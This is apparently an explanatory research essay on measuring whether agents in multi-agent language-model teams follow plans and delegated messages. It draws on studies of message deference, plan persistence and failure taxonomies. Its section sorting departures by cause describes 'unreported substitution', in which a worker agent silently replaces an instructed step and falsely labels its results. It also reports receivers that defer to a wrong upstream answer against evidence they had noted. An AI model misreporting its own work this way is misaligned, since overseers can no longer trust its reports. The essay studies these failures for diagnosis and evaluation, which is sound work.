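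With three teams, the system was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as a single team when it stopped at the first answer, with about the same success rate. When it combined the teams' answers instead, it solved, on average, three more of GAIA's 53 easiest validation questions, five more of the 86 harder ones, and one more of the 26 hardest.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of writing the initial plans. In repeated planning, the model answers the same prompt several times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. In diverse planning, the model is given the earlier plans and has to write a different one, which might change the approach, the agents or the order. On the 53 easiest questions, diverse planning had no clear advantage, and the teams using repeated planning solved more questions, took less time and cost less. The researchers suspect that the model sometimes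 added unnecessary steps just to make a plan different.

Success, time and cost don't show whether the teams followed their plans. Two teams can follow very different plans and both get the right answer, because many GAIA questions have several good routes. We would expect a null result for success if the plans controlled the route and all the routes worked about equally well.

We would also expect this if the plans had no influence. Zhang and colleagues point out that the initial plans are more like high-level thoughts than strict instructions, and that the orchestrator adjusts its plan as it goes. Teams that start from different plans could soon converge on the same default workflow.

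M1-Parallel's comparison has no condition in which the plans are identical. High-temperature sampling already produces some variety, so interpreting the result requires knowing how much more the diverse plans differed from one another. Asking for diverse plans may also have lowered their average quality while making it more likely that one of them would work, and the two effects could cancel out. With only 53 questions, one run in each condition could easily miss a difference of nearly 20 percentage points. M1-Parallel ran each question three times, which helps, but it could still miss a gain of two or three questions.

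To find out whether the plans changed the teams' routes, we can compare how much runs differ from one another:

Effect on route = average distance between runs with different plans − average distance between runs with the same plan

The distance between two runs could be the share of steps they don't have in common. If runs with the same plan differ in 30% of their steps and runs with different plans differ in 32%, the plan has little effect on which steps the agents take. If the second figure is 60%, the plan has a large effect, even if both groups answer the same number of questions.

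The same-plan runs are essential because these teams already vary so much. On the easiest questions, the fastest of three teams averaged 5 steps and 125 seconds, while the slowest averaged 12 steps and 301 seconds. Each team had its own plan, but each also sampled its actions separately and had its own web delays, so the plans may explain only part of the spread.

### The same plan for different workers

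We can also store the plan and give the same text to different executors. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *PLAN-AND-PATCH* with one planner and one executor, so their results are evidence about pipelines, not teams. They used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and 100 tasks in TextCraft, where the agent gathers ingredients and crafts an item from them.

Two small planners produced the plans in two formats, one with machine-readable markers around each step and the other with headings and numbered sentences. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the far more capable Claude Sonnet 5 then carried out the same stored plans under the same limits. The ranges in the table span the results for the two planners.

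| Tasks and plan format | Success with Qwen3-8B | Success with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, markers | 44.0–45.5% | 94.8–96.3% |
| ALFWorld, numbered sentences | 61.9–67.9% | 94.8–95.5% |
| TextCraft, markers | 63.0–66.0% | 94.0% |
| TextCraft, numbered sentences | 69.0–78.0% | 94.0–96.0% |

When the plan text was held fixed, replacing Qwen3-8B with Sonnet 5 as the executor raised success on ALFWorld by about 50 points for plans with markers and by 27 to 34 points for plans in numbered sentences. Changing the format shifted Qwen3-8B's success rate by 18 to 22 points but barely affected Sonnet 5's. This is a real-data example of the negative interaction in the four-cell table. A ceiling effect may explain part of the interaction, since Sonnet 5's success rate was already near 95%. The researchers also retrained the planners for each format, so the plans may differ in more than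 layout.

The method calls for the executor to follow the plan strictly, step by step. Sonnet 5 may have done that better, but it may also have departed from the plan when a step didn't work. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Of the Qwen3-8B runs that failed on ALFWorld, 106 had an identifiable failing step, and in 103 of these it was identical to a step in a reference plan built from an expert's solution. In 89, the executor was trying to pick something up. So the text of the failing step was usually fine, although an earlier step may have sent the agent to the wrong place.

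Sonnet 5 had also carried out the expert-based reference plans for the same 134 tasks, as a check on those plans, and succeeded on 91.0% of the tasks. It succeeded on five to seven more with the small planners' plans. That difference is small, but its direction would be odd if the content of the plans limited Sonnet 5's success.

We most need a test of Sonnet 5 on the same tasks without any plan. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 38.1% of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan, so the plans with markers raised its success rate by only 6 or 7 points. If Sonnet 5 also reached 95% without a plan, its results would measure its skill at household tasks, not its use of plans.

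A planner can also help a worker in ways that we wouldn't ordinarily call planning. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025) describes a map-analysis system in which a planner guides a worker. Accuracy was 85.71% when both ran on GPT-4o and fell to as low as 12.86% with only a worker, figures consistent with 60 and 9 correct out of 70 tasks. But the planner also told the worker which functions to use, so removing it took away technical guidance as well as the division of the task into steps.

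### Workers that do only what they are told

A capable worker fills gaps in its instructions, which makes it hard to tell how much the instructions contributed to the result. For example, "Find out what competing bicycles cost" doesn't specify which bicycles, shops or currency to use, and a language model chooses these without comment. An ordinary program would stop for lack of input, so replacing the language-model workers with such programs shows how much the plan specifies by itself.

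Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, tried both kinds of worker under the same orchestrator. The task was a logic puzzle about matching four houses with their residents, colours, pets and drinks. One worker had clues linking two facts about the same house, another had clues about which houses are neighbours, and the third had clues that rule out possibilities. In each round, the orchestrator chose a worker and a question, and the answer went into a shared memory of the remaining options.

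| Workers | Result | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Justified deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in ordinary language | solved | 48 | 13 | 88.9% |
| Language models, clues in a logic notation | solved | 40 | 14 | 81.0% |
| Logic programs in Prolog | stuck | 31 | 5 | 100% |

The last column shows how many of a worker's deductions followed from its clues. The language models crossed out options that their own clues didn't rule out, 4 in the first run and 12 in the second. The logic programs never did this, and their team got stuck, with the orchestrator repeatedly asking similar questions. Osama and colleagues suggest that the language-model teams may owe part of their success to these unjustified deductions rather than to good coordination.

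It seems unlikely that the team failed because literal workers couldn't solve this puzzle. Each step of the solution follows from the shared memory, one worker's clues and the rule that no two houses share a value. For example, the third worker can rule out David for the first house, which leaves Alice, and the first worker's clue then makes that house red. A program that applies the no-sharing rule could finish the puzzle if the orchestrator sent it the right questions in a sensible order. In exploratory runs with additional checks on the orchestrator's plan, a team with logic programs solved the puzzle. However, the prompts also changed in those runs, and the original programs may have had limits of their own.

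The study used one puzzle and reports representative single runs, so it doesn't show how often either kind of team succeeds. The written plan also wasn't fixed. The orchestrator reacted to the shared memory in every round, so the logic programs and the language models faced different questions. The study is good evidence that flexible workers can hide an orchestrator's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how complete any particular plan was.

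We could get a similar measurement from language-model workers by having them stop and ask whenever the message they receive leaves a choice open. If A has to ask nine questions before it can look up a price, the plan specified very little of what A normally does.

### Changing only the plan inside a team

We can separate the effect of the plan from the rest of the orchestrator's work by having one model write the plan and another manage the run. Suppose the bicycle team writes good reports 40% of the time with a weak orchestrator and 70% with a strong one. If we swap their plans, the weak orchestrator's success rate rises to 44% and the strong one's falls to 66%. Then 4 of the 30 points come from the plans and 26 from everything else the orchestrator does. If the managing model can revise the plan, we also have to record how long it uses the original version.

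No published experiment appears to have randomised only the plan text inside a multi-agent team and compared what the agents did. M1-Parallel varied how the initial plans were produced, but compared only outcomes.

*AOrchestra* (2026) varied a different piece of text, the background information that the orchestrator passes to a worker, and kept the worker's model, tools and standing instructions the same. Average accuracy was 86% when workers received no context, 84% when they received all of it and 96% when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. The scores for the three difficulty levels fit a set of 50 questions, of which workers would have answered 42 correctly with no context, 42 with all of it and 46 with selected context. Those counts give averages of 84%, 84% and 92%, so two of the published averages don't follow from the scores by level. With either set of figures, the advantage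 of selected context is four or five questions.

Software exists for a proper experiment on plan text. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes selective replay, a method for debugging teams of agents. It records the result of every model and tool call in a run, then restarts the team and feeds it the recorded results up to a chosen point. The replay stops if a new call doesn't match the recorded one. At the chosen point, the method makes a change, and the agents run live from there.

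In a plan experiment, the researcher would continue the run from the point after the orchestrator has written the plan and before any worker has received a message. Everything earlier would be identical in every arm, and the researcher could insert the original plan, a reworded one, a placebo or a plan from another orchestrator. Each version, including the original, needs many live continuations because the agents sample their actions afresh every time. A run that failed the first time might well succeed on a second try with nothing changed.

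## Testing whether workers use what they are sent, and for how long

Suppose we restart the bicycle team just after planning, add a line to the plan telling A to leave out second-hand bicycles, and find that A's price list still includes them. We can't yet conclude that A ignored the plan. The orchestrator may have left the line out of A's message, or the software may have cut it off. A may also have followed the line for its first few searches and stopped following it before writing the list.

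The line has to get through four links, and each needs its own test.

| Link | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | the orchestrator writes only "find prices" | compare the message with the plan, and check whether a fresh worker could do the step from the message alone |
| Arrival | a length limit removes the end of the message | look for the line in the log of A's input |
| Use | A reads the line and lists second-hand bicycles anyway | run A with the message shown, hidden, swapped for one from another job, and reversed ("only second-hand bicycles") |
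| Persistence | A obeys for three shops and then stops | compare the line's effect on early and late steps |

Suppose the four links hold in 90%, 95%, 80% and 60% of runs, with each percentage counting only the runs where the earlier links held. The line then shapes the final list in 41% of runs (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60). Someone who saw only the 41% might make A's instructions more forceful, even though the biggest loss comes at the last link, where A loses track of them.

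### What the message leaves out

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) split communication into sufficiency (whether a type of message can carry what the receiver needs), selection (whether the sender picks the relevant facts) and utilisation (whether the receiver uses them correctly). They gave two or three agents different evidence in synthetic tasks with known correct answers.

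An accurate message can still be useless. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both connectors are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, and the two reports together reveal nothing. Had the agents named the connectors, the answer would be certain. Chu and Shen measure this loss as

Δ = *R*(reports) − *R*(all evidence)

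*R* is the lowest average log loss that any reader could achieve with that information, where log loss is a penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual outcome. For the connectors, Δ is ln 2 − 0, or about 0.69. In nine versions of another task, Qwen3.5-27B's increase in log loss from receiving only probabilities was within 0.02 of the calculated Δ. The bicycle team could lose information in the same way if A reported that prices "look competitive" and B reported that the law "looks manageable". C couldn't tell from these summaries whether any particular model is both affordable and legal.

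To check selection, they compared the facts that reached the final reader with the facts it needed. In one task, two agents had to decide whether a product met an order's requirements, taking turns to share facts within a 64-token limit. Qwen3.5-9B got 10 of 60 cases wrong and the 27B model got 7 wrong. In each of these cases a needed fact was missing, and the same model answered correctly when it received all the facts. The protocol advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although all three of the speaker's relevant facts would have fitted within its share of the limit. The errors therefore came from how the protocol divided the space, and a better reader wouldn't have prevented them.

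Final results can hide such failures. In another task, one agent held a table of yes-or-no decisions and a second agent, the reader, knew which row mattered. When the first agent had to choose which rows to send without knowing the question, the needed row reached the reader in only 10 of 100 cases with the 9B model and 19 with the 27B model. The readers still answered correctly in 66 and 69 cases, respectively, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is often right.

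The reader rarely showed that it was guessing. When the 9B agents spoke in turn, the agent that knew the question sometimes sent an empty message. All 18 errors in these exchanges occurred when the question never arrived, and in 17 of them the reader answered with complete certainty. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges but answered correctly in all 16 where both the question and the row arrived.

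A complete message doesn't guarantee correct use either. Qwen3.5-27B received a full table of 1,024 rows in compressed form and answered 22 of 25 questions. Given the same prompts and eight times as much room to reason, it answered all 25. So a worker that seems to ignore part of a long message may just have too little room to reason through it.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the previous result, and made the delegated instruction for one stage ambiguous. The final answer was correct in 9 of 30 runs (30%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 47%). When they recast the same calculation as a loan approval with four job roles, it was correct in 40% of runs. They suggest that the business context helped the agent infer what to do, but the difference is only three runs. When they repeated the arithmetic version,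 Sonnet 4.6 was correct in 33% of runs, the larger Opus 4.8 in 10% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 20%, so a more capable model didn't obviously guess better.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single Claude agent, rather than a real team, worked through all the stages, and that the faults were in its prompts. The test still helps separate the content of instructions from workers' use of them. If a worker can't tell which operation the orchestrator wanted, its wrong action isn't evidence that it disregards instructions.

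### Messages shown, hidden and reversed

Once the log shows that a complete message arrived, we can test whether the worker uses it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of agents in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. A sender drafts an answer with its reasoning, and a receiver gets the draft and gives the final answer. In the main comparison, the receiver also has its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database, so it could often answer correctly without the draft.

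The researchers tested five receivers (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus) on 750 tasks from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA test answering questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o mini was the main sender. In the hidden condition, the researchers replaced the draft with "N/A" or a similar placeholder and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

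A receiver counted as able to solve a task alone if it solved it in at least two of three attempts without the message. 2,667 combinations of receiver and task met this standard. In 297 of them (11.1%), the receiver got the task wrong when shown the message. The rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, at 32%, and lowest for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 1.5%.

These rates include tasks where the sender was right, so they understate how often a wrong message makes a worker miss a question it could answer alone. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini missed 13% of the questions it could answer alone. In a separate experiment limited to tasks where the sender was wrong, it missed 27%.

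When receivers changed a right answer to a wrong one, they mostly copied the sender's mistake. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these changes, and in 77 (94%) the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. All 82 came from HotpotQA and LBMusique, so the audit doesn't cover the database queries, where receivers lost correct answers most often.

The messages also corrected many errors, so the average effect is misleading. With the message, GPT-4o mini failed 12 BIRD tasks that it could solve alone and solved 14 that it couldn't. The message therefore changed the outcome of 26 of the 150 tasks, but the net gain was only 2 tasks, or 1.3 percentage points. Across all receivers and benchmarks, the average effect for receivers with their own evidence was −0.6 points (interval −4.1 to 3.3). We should count the changes in each direction before concluding that workers don't use a message.

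In the reversed condition, another model rewrote the sender's message to support a different conclusion, correcting wrong answers and making right ones wrong. The table gives average scores out of 100, based on how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Tasks | Message hidden | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, sender wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, sender right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
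| LBMusique, sender wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| LBMusique, sender right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

The receivers' answers followed the message in both directions. The rewriting changed much of the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so the researchers also tried changing only the final answer and at most one sentence. On LBMusique, this turned 12 of 48 correct answers wrong for GPT-4o mini and 13 of 51 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 3 of 49 for Kimi K2.6. On BIRD, it changed only one answer across three receivers.

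The sender's own mistakes also did the most damage on BIRD. A natural mistake follows from the reasoning that precedes it, while an edited conclusion contradicts that reasoning. Asking receivers to reason step by step also affected the two kinds of error differently. On HotpotQA, it reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of following planted errors from 45% to 9%, but did not reliably protect against the sender's natural errors. This resembles the earlier finding that reasoning models often disregard sentences they wouldn't have written themselves. The problem with handwritten text may therefore affect workers as well as orchestrators.

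### Does it matter who sent the message?

Gong and colleagues tested whether the receivers were deferring to a colleague. They took HotpotQA questions that the receiver could answer alone but the sender got wrong, and varied how the prompt introduced the same draft. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

| How the prompt introduced the draft | GPT-4o mini (of 64) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi K2.6 (of 70) |
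|---|---|---|---|
| Draft hidden | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, but evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The row with the draft hidden shows that few answers change without a message. The other rows differ by no more than chance would produce. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, most comparisons also rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Kimi K2.6 changed too few answers to tell, as did all the receivers on LBMusique.

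The receivers' written reasoning is sometimes odd. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted both facts, wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then gave the same answer "for consistency". Two people read 60 such cases from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, and in nearly all of them the receiver cited relevant evidence and still followed the sender. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but these receivers had clearly processed the evidence.

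### From answers to instructions

These experiments concern answers, whereas a delegation message mostly contains instructions. The results still apply fairly directly when one worker passes its findings to another. If worker A reports a wrong price and worker C has the correct one in a document, C is in much the same position as Gong and colleagues' receivers and may well repeat A's figure.

The results are weaker evidence about whether A will carry out its assignment. Evidence can contradict an answer, but nothing in A's context contradicts the instruction "leave out second-hand bicycles". A also never sees the firm's request, so it is more like the receivers that got no evidence of their own. For those receivers, seeing the sender's message raised GPT-4o mini's score by 27 to 72 points, depending on the benchmark. A should be even more likely to comply because models are trained to follow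 instructions.

On the other hand, copying an answer takes no effort and finishes the job, while checking ten shops takes dozens of calls, and A can drift back to its usual way of working at any of them. None of the source labels described a manager with authority over the receiver, so the experiment also can't show whether workers treat messages from an orchestrator differently. Gong and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with definite answers and say that open-ended work and longer chains of agents remain untested.

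We can test instructions under the same conditions by scoring actions. If we reverse the line telling A to leave out second-hand bicycles, A should list only second-hand ones. Hiding the line shows what A does by default. If A leaves out second-hand bicycles in 85% of runs with the original line, 50% with it hidden and 10% with it reversed, the line has a large effect in both directions. If all three figures are near 50%, A isn't using the line.

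### The effect of receiving any message at all

Hiding a message, like deleting a plan, removes more than its content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2027) study agents that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. To separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message, they compare four conditions: no message, the sender's message about the current problem, the sender's message about a different problem from the same test, and a message that the receiver generates for itself with the same amount of computation.

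If *U* is the success rate in each condition, then

*U*(current) − *U*(none) = [*U*(other) − *U*(none)] + [*U*(current) − *U*(other)]

The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message about another problem, and the second is what the content for this problem adds. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the values were −1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 percentage points. The overall effect was small because the specific content offset most of the harm from receiving a message. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the same model gained 15.00 points from communication, and 8.33 of those remained when the message was about a different problem.

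These figures come from 100 and 60 problems, and the pattern changed with the model. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, both parts had the opposite sign (+1.67 = 3.96 − 2.29), though with only 60 problems this may be noise.

Useful content can come from the receiver itself. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message than with a message about another problem, but 2 points lower than with a message it made for itself. The interval for the second difference includes zero, so we can't say which of those two messages was better. The equivalent test for a plan is to have A write its own plan for finding prices. If A does equally well with its own plan, the orchestrator's plan may be useful to A without containing anything A couldn't have worked out.

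Mismatched messages need more care when they are in text. A message from another job might tell A to price coffee machines, and if A does so, that shows it uses its messages. But A's poor bicycle report doesn't measure the effect of irrelevant text, because the message gave A a different task. To measure that effect, we can send A the earlier placebo about how the firm files its reports and keep A's basic task in every condition.

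### Replay pairing

A worker may use a message well at first and then stop using it. Mehta and Datta developed a method called replay pairing to measure how much a plan still affects a model's internal computation at later steps. They tested it on single agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld.

Before the agent's second action, the researchers ask it for a step-by-step plan, which then stays in its history. They also build a second history with the same actions, observations and written thoughts, but without the plan or the request for it. At every later step, they run the model on both histories and stop just before it responds. They ignore what the model would have done next under the second history, so both histories continue with the same events.

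They then compare the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer of the network. If **h**ₐ is the hidden state with the plan exchange and **h**ᵦ the one without it, then

Contrast = 1 − cos(**h**ₐ, **h**ᵦ) = 1 − (**h**ₐ · **h**ᵦ) / (‖**h**ₐ‖ ‖**h**ᵦ‖)

The contrast is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the contrast is 0.04. The real lists for Llama-3.1-70B have 8,192 numbers each.

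Before the plan, the contrast was practically zero, as expected for identical histories. In 80 tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the average over 15 layers was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In 20 tasks with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 at the first action to 0.068 at the second.

In an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B on 15 tasks, the contrast instead grew over the run, reaching about 0.13 by the last calls. Mehta and Datta don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because these runs were longer and the model reasons at length before each action. The final value is close to the level Llama-3.1-70B dropped to after one action, so the models may differ more in the timing of the effect than in its eventual size.

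Mehta and Datta name several confounds. Besides the plan's content, the two histories differ in length, in the position of each word and in the structure of the conversation. Both histories also include the agent's later thoughts, which may repeat parts of the plan, so the history without the plan can still contain some of it. These confounds could increase or reduce the contrast. To separate them, the researchers would need to test filler of the same length, shuffled plans, paraphrases and plans with parts removed, and they tested none of these.

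Reasoning models make the repetition worse, because they often restate the plan before acting. Any deletion of that reasoning has to apply to both histories. When researchers deleted it from only one, the histories already differed before the agent had written any plan, with a contrast of 0.02 at the layer they examined.

### Why a fading contrast doesn't mean the plan was forgotten

The method compares a model that has the plan exchange in its history with one that never saw it. It doesn't test whether a model forgot a plan it had read, because the full text of the plan stays in the first history at every step, and the model can use it again when it becomes relevant.

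Some of the drop would probably occur regardless of what the plan contained, because recent text tends to strongly influence the hidden state at the end of a prompt. At the first action, only one of the two histories ends with a plan. One step later, both end with the same action and observation.

The plan may also have already influenced the agent's earlier actions. If the agent went to the fridge because of the plan, and both histories now record that it is standing there, opening the door is the obvious next move with or without the plan. The plan could matter again six steps later, when the agent has to choose between the microwave and the sink.

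A small contrast might be enough to change an action, since the method measures how far the internal states differ, not what the model does. Zhang and Emu likewise found that large changes in a receiver's first predicted word didn't reliably coincide with better results, and that some runs with small changes still improved.

Mehta and Datta looked for a link between the contrast and behaviour. They took 31 runs in which a language-model judge had found a clear deviation from the plan. In 74% of them, the contrast dropped below 0.05 before the first deviation, about four and a half steps earlier on average. But the contrast falls early in most Llama runs, so the drop would come before almost anything that happens late in a run. We would need the same figure for runs that stayed on plan to know whether the drop predicts deviations.

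### Keeping the plan but losing the rest

If workers lose track of plans because the software removes old messages, protecting the plan from removal should help. Mehta and Datta tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 30 ALFWorld tasks, running each task five times under four policies. One policy added reminders when a predictor based on the model's hidden state triggered them, about six times per run.

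| What stayed in the agent's context | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Standing instructions and the last four messages | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| The same as the second row, plus reminders of the plan | 37 of 150 (24.7%) |

Cutting the history reduced success by 35 points, and keeping the plan recovered none of that loss. An agent that knows it has to find a mug, clean it and put it in the coffee machine still needs to remember which cupboards it has searched. Similarly, a plan that tells A to compare ten shops is little help if A can't remember which ones it has visited.

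No policy removed only the plan and kept the rest of the history, so the test doesn't rule out that the plan accounts for some of the 56.7%. The policies also left different amounts of text in the context. The researchers report no confidence intervals because they no longer have the results for each task, and differences of two or four runs in 150 could easily be chance.

In a separate test on 30 tasks without this cutting, inserting the plan again during the run changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. The programming agents, however, did better with reminders every five steps. The difference may be because household tasks fill the context with much less distracting text.

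### Deferring to a message and then losing track of it

Gong's receivers followed messages too readily, while the plan's effect on Llama's internal state shrank after a single action. These results are compatible because Gong's receivers had the message in front of them, and it offered exactly the answer they had to give next. Llama's plan was further back in the context with each step and was mostly about later actions. The studies also measured different things (final answers in Gong's, hidden states in the Llama study), so neither shows what the other's agents would have done.

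The same worker could make both mistakes. Suppose a message tells A to start with a certain catalogue, leave out second-hand bicycles and give prices in euros. A opens the catalogue at once and uses its figures, although the cover shows that it is three years old. Twenty calls later, A writes up its list in the local currency because it has lost track of the instruction to use euros, as it might lose track of a promise to another worker.

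To measure this in actions, we can put a harmless, arbitrary requirement in the message and vary when it applies. A might have to record the name of each shop in capitals, starting at the second shop in some runs and the twentieth in others. The effect at step *k* is

*E*(*k*) = *P*(A does it at step *k* | the line is in the message) − *P*(A does it at step *k* | the line is absent)

If *E* is 90 points at the second shop and 30 at the twentieth, the line's influence on what A does has faded, regardless of A's hidden states. We then check the input log to see whether the line was still in A's context, since otherwise the problem is that it didn't reach A. If it was there, we repeat the line just before the twentieth shop in some runs and insert an irrelevant note in others. If only the repeated line brings the effect back to 90, A had lost track of the requirement but would still follow it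 when reminded. If neither does, A may have dropped the requirement for a reason.

The risk also depends on how the system delegates. An Anthropic subagent gets one message at the start and may work from it for a long time, so a line near the end of that message may need to affect its work many steps later. A Magentic-One worker gets a new instruction each time the orchestrator calls on it, so its instruction is nearly always recent and fading is less of a problem. But the orchestrator has to keep using its own plan over many turns, and a worker that follows whatever it has just read won't correct the orchestrator when it drifts from that plan.

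## Sorting departures from the plan by cause

The tests so far compare many runs, but people often have only one run and want to know why a worker in it did something the plan didn't call for.

Suppose step 1 of the bicycle plan now tells A to take prices from ten shops' own websites, but A's list contains prices from a comparison site. This departure could have any of five causes.

| Cause | What happened |
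|---|---|
| Justified adaptation | The shops' sites went down during the run, so A used the comparison site and said so in its list |
| Inability | The shops' sites block automated browsers, so A could never have opened them |
| Misunderstanding | A's message said "shop prices", and A took this to include shop prices shown on a comparison site |
| Forgetting | A used the shops' sites for the first three shops, then drifted to the comparison site as search results filled its context |
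| Unreported substitution | A could open the sites and had a clear instruction, but used the comparison site from the start and labelled the prices "from the shops" |

An adherence score wouldn't distinguish between these five causes, but they need different remedies. For example, a reminder helps with forgetting but not with a blocked website.

### Five questions to ask

Before asking why A departed from the plan, we should check that it did. If the plan named the shops' sites but the orchestrator's message told A to use the comparison site, A followed its instructions, and it was the orchestrator that departed from the plan.

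To check whether the step was feasible, we give it to several fresh copies of A with the same tools and limits. If none of them can do it, inability caused the departure, and the plan needs to change.

The earlier tests for arrival and persistence show whether worker A received the line and whether it still affected A later in the run. If the line arrived and a clearer version fixes the problem, A probably misinterpreted the original. If repeating the line late in the run fixes it, the line had probably lost its effect on A by then.

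A change in circumstances can explain A's departure from the plan only if A saw the change before it departed. If A switched to the comparison site at 10:10 and the shops' sites went down at 10:30, the outage can't be the reason A switched.

We check whether worker A reported the change by comparing its account of its work with its logged actions. For example, if A never opened a shop's site, the label "from the shops" on its list is false.

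**Did the other agents adjust?** C's draft should say that the prices come from a comparison site. If A reported the switch to the orchestrator but the orchestrator didn't tell C, the firm gets a misleading report even though A acted properly.

The answers about reporting and adjustment should go in a separate column from the cause, because A can have a good reason to switch and still tell nobody. We call a departure an unreported substitution only if A could do the step, had the instruction and understood it, nothing relevant had changed, and A replaced the step without saying so. This label doesn't require evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone.

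A change of circumstances also doesn't justify every response. Suppose the plan bars B from using outside legal databases because the firm wants to keep its intentions private. If the government's website goes down, B can look for another public copy of the law or report that it is stuck, but it still isn't allowed to use an outside database.

### MAST

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. Six experts read about 150 of them closely and described what went wrong. The researchers refined these descriptions into MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure that three people applied consistently (a kappa of 0.88). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. In a test against human experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

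Five of the 14 kinds bear most directly on plans.

| Failure | Share of all labels | What it could look like in the bicycle team |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | A writes that it will open a shop's site, then opens the comparison site |
| Disobeyed task specification | 11.8% | A's instructions exclude second-hand bicycles, and A lists them |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | B drifts into the history of import duties |
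| Ignored another agent's input | 1.9% | C drafts the report without B's findings |
| Disobeyed role specification | 1.5% | A starts drafting the report itself |

These figures come from the third version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions. Agent Communications Vault's *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a reader's notes on the second version, gives 42% for specification problems and 37% for misalignment between agents. The corresponding figures in the third version are 44.2% and about 32%.

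The shares of the 14 kinds add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the labels, not of runs. This means a share can change even when the behaviour it describes doesn't. For example, failures to check the work make up 23.5% of the labels. If developers eliminated all of them, the share for disobeyed specifications would rise from 11.8% to 15.4%, even though agents disobeyed no more often than before.

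The five shares add up to about 36%, but this isn't the share of failures that were departures from a written plan. A task specification may come from the user rather than an orchestrator, and some departures are counted under other labels, such as stopping too early (6.2%).

MAST's labels mostly describe what an observer can see, so one label can cover several causes. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a word game without a fixed word bank, but ChatDev wrote one with a fixed list. The researchers label such cases as disobeyed specifications and name three possible causes: the system's design, an unclear prompt and the limits of the model. In our terms, the programmer agent might never have received the requirement, misread it, or been unable to meet it.

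In another run, a supervisor agent kept failing to log in because the agent in charge of the phone service hadn't sent it the required username format. The supervisor didn't request it either. The label for this run is "information withholding", but Cemri and colleagues point out that information can also go missing because an agent ignored it or lost it from its context. We would need the supervisor's input log to tell these causes apart.

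Model judges may also disagree about the label. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, judges sometimes chose different failure labels for the same run, even with the same inputs and definitions. Those judges saw only the final response and the correct answer.

### The failure that sank the run

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses nine labels to sort 170 failed runs by their critical failure, the earliest failure from which the agents didn't recover. The label "instruction/plan adherence failure" covers agents that skip required steps or add unplanned ones. The most common label, also shown in the table, is misinterpretation of a tool's output.

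| Source of the failed runs | Runs | Adherence failure | Misread output |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, a single agent serving retail customers | 39 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Flash, several agents following a troubleshooting guide | 42 | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 18.2% | 34.1% |
| Earlier collections of failures, including MAST's | 45 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Adherence failures caused 41 of the 170 runs (24%) to fail. The differences between systems could easily be due to chance, since Magentic-One's rate of 18.2% reflects 8 failed runs and has a 95% interval of about 10% to 32%.

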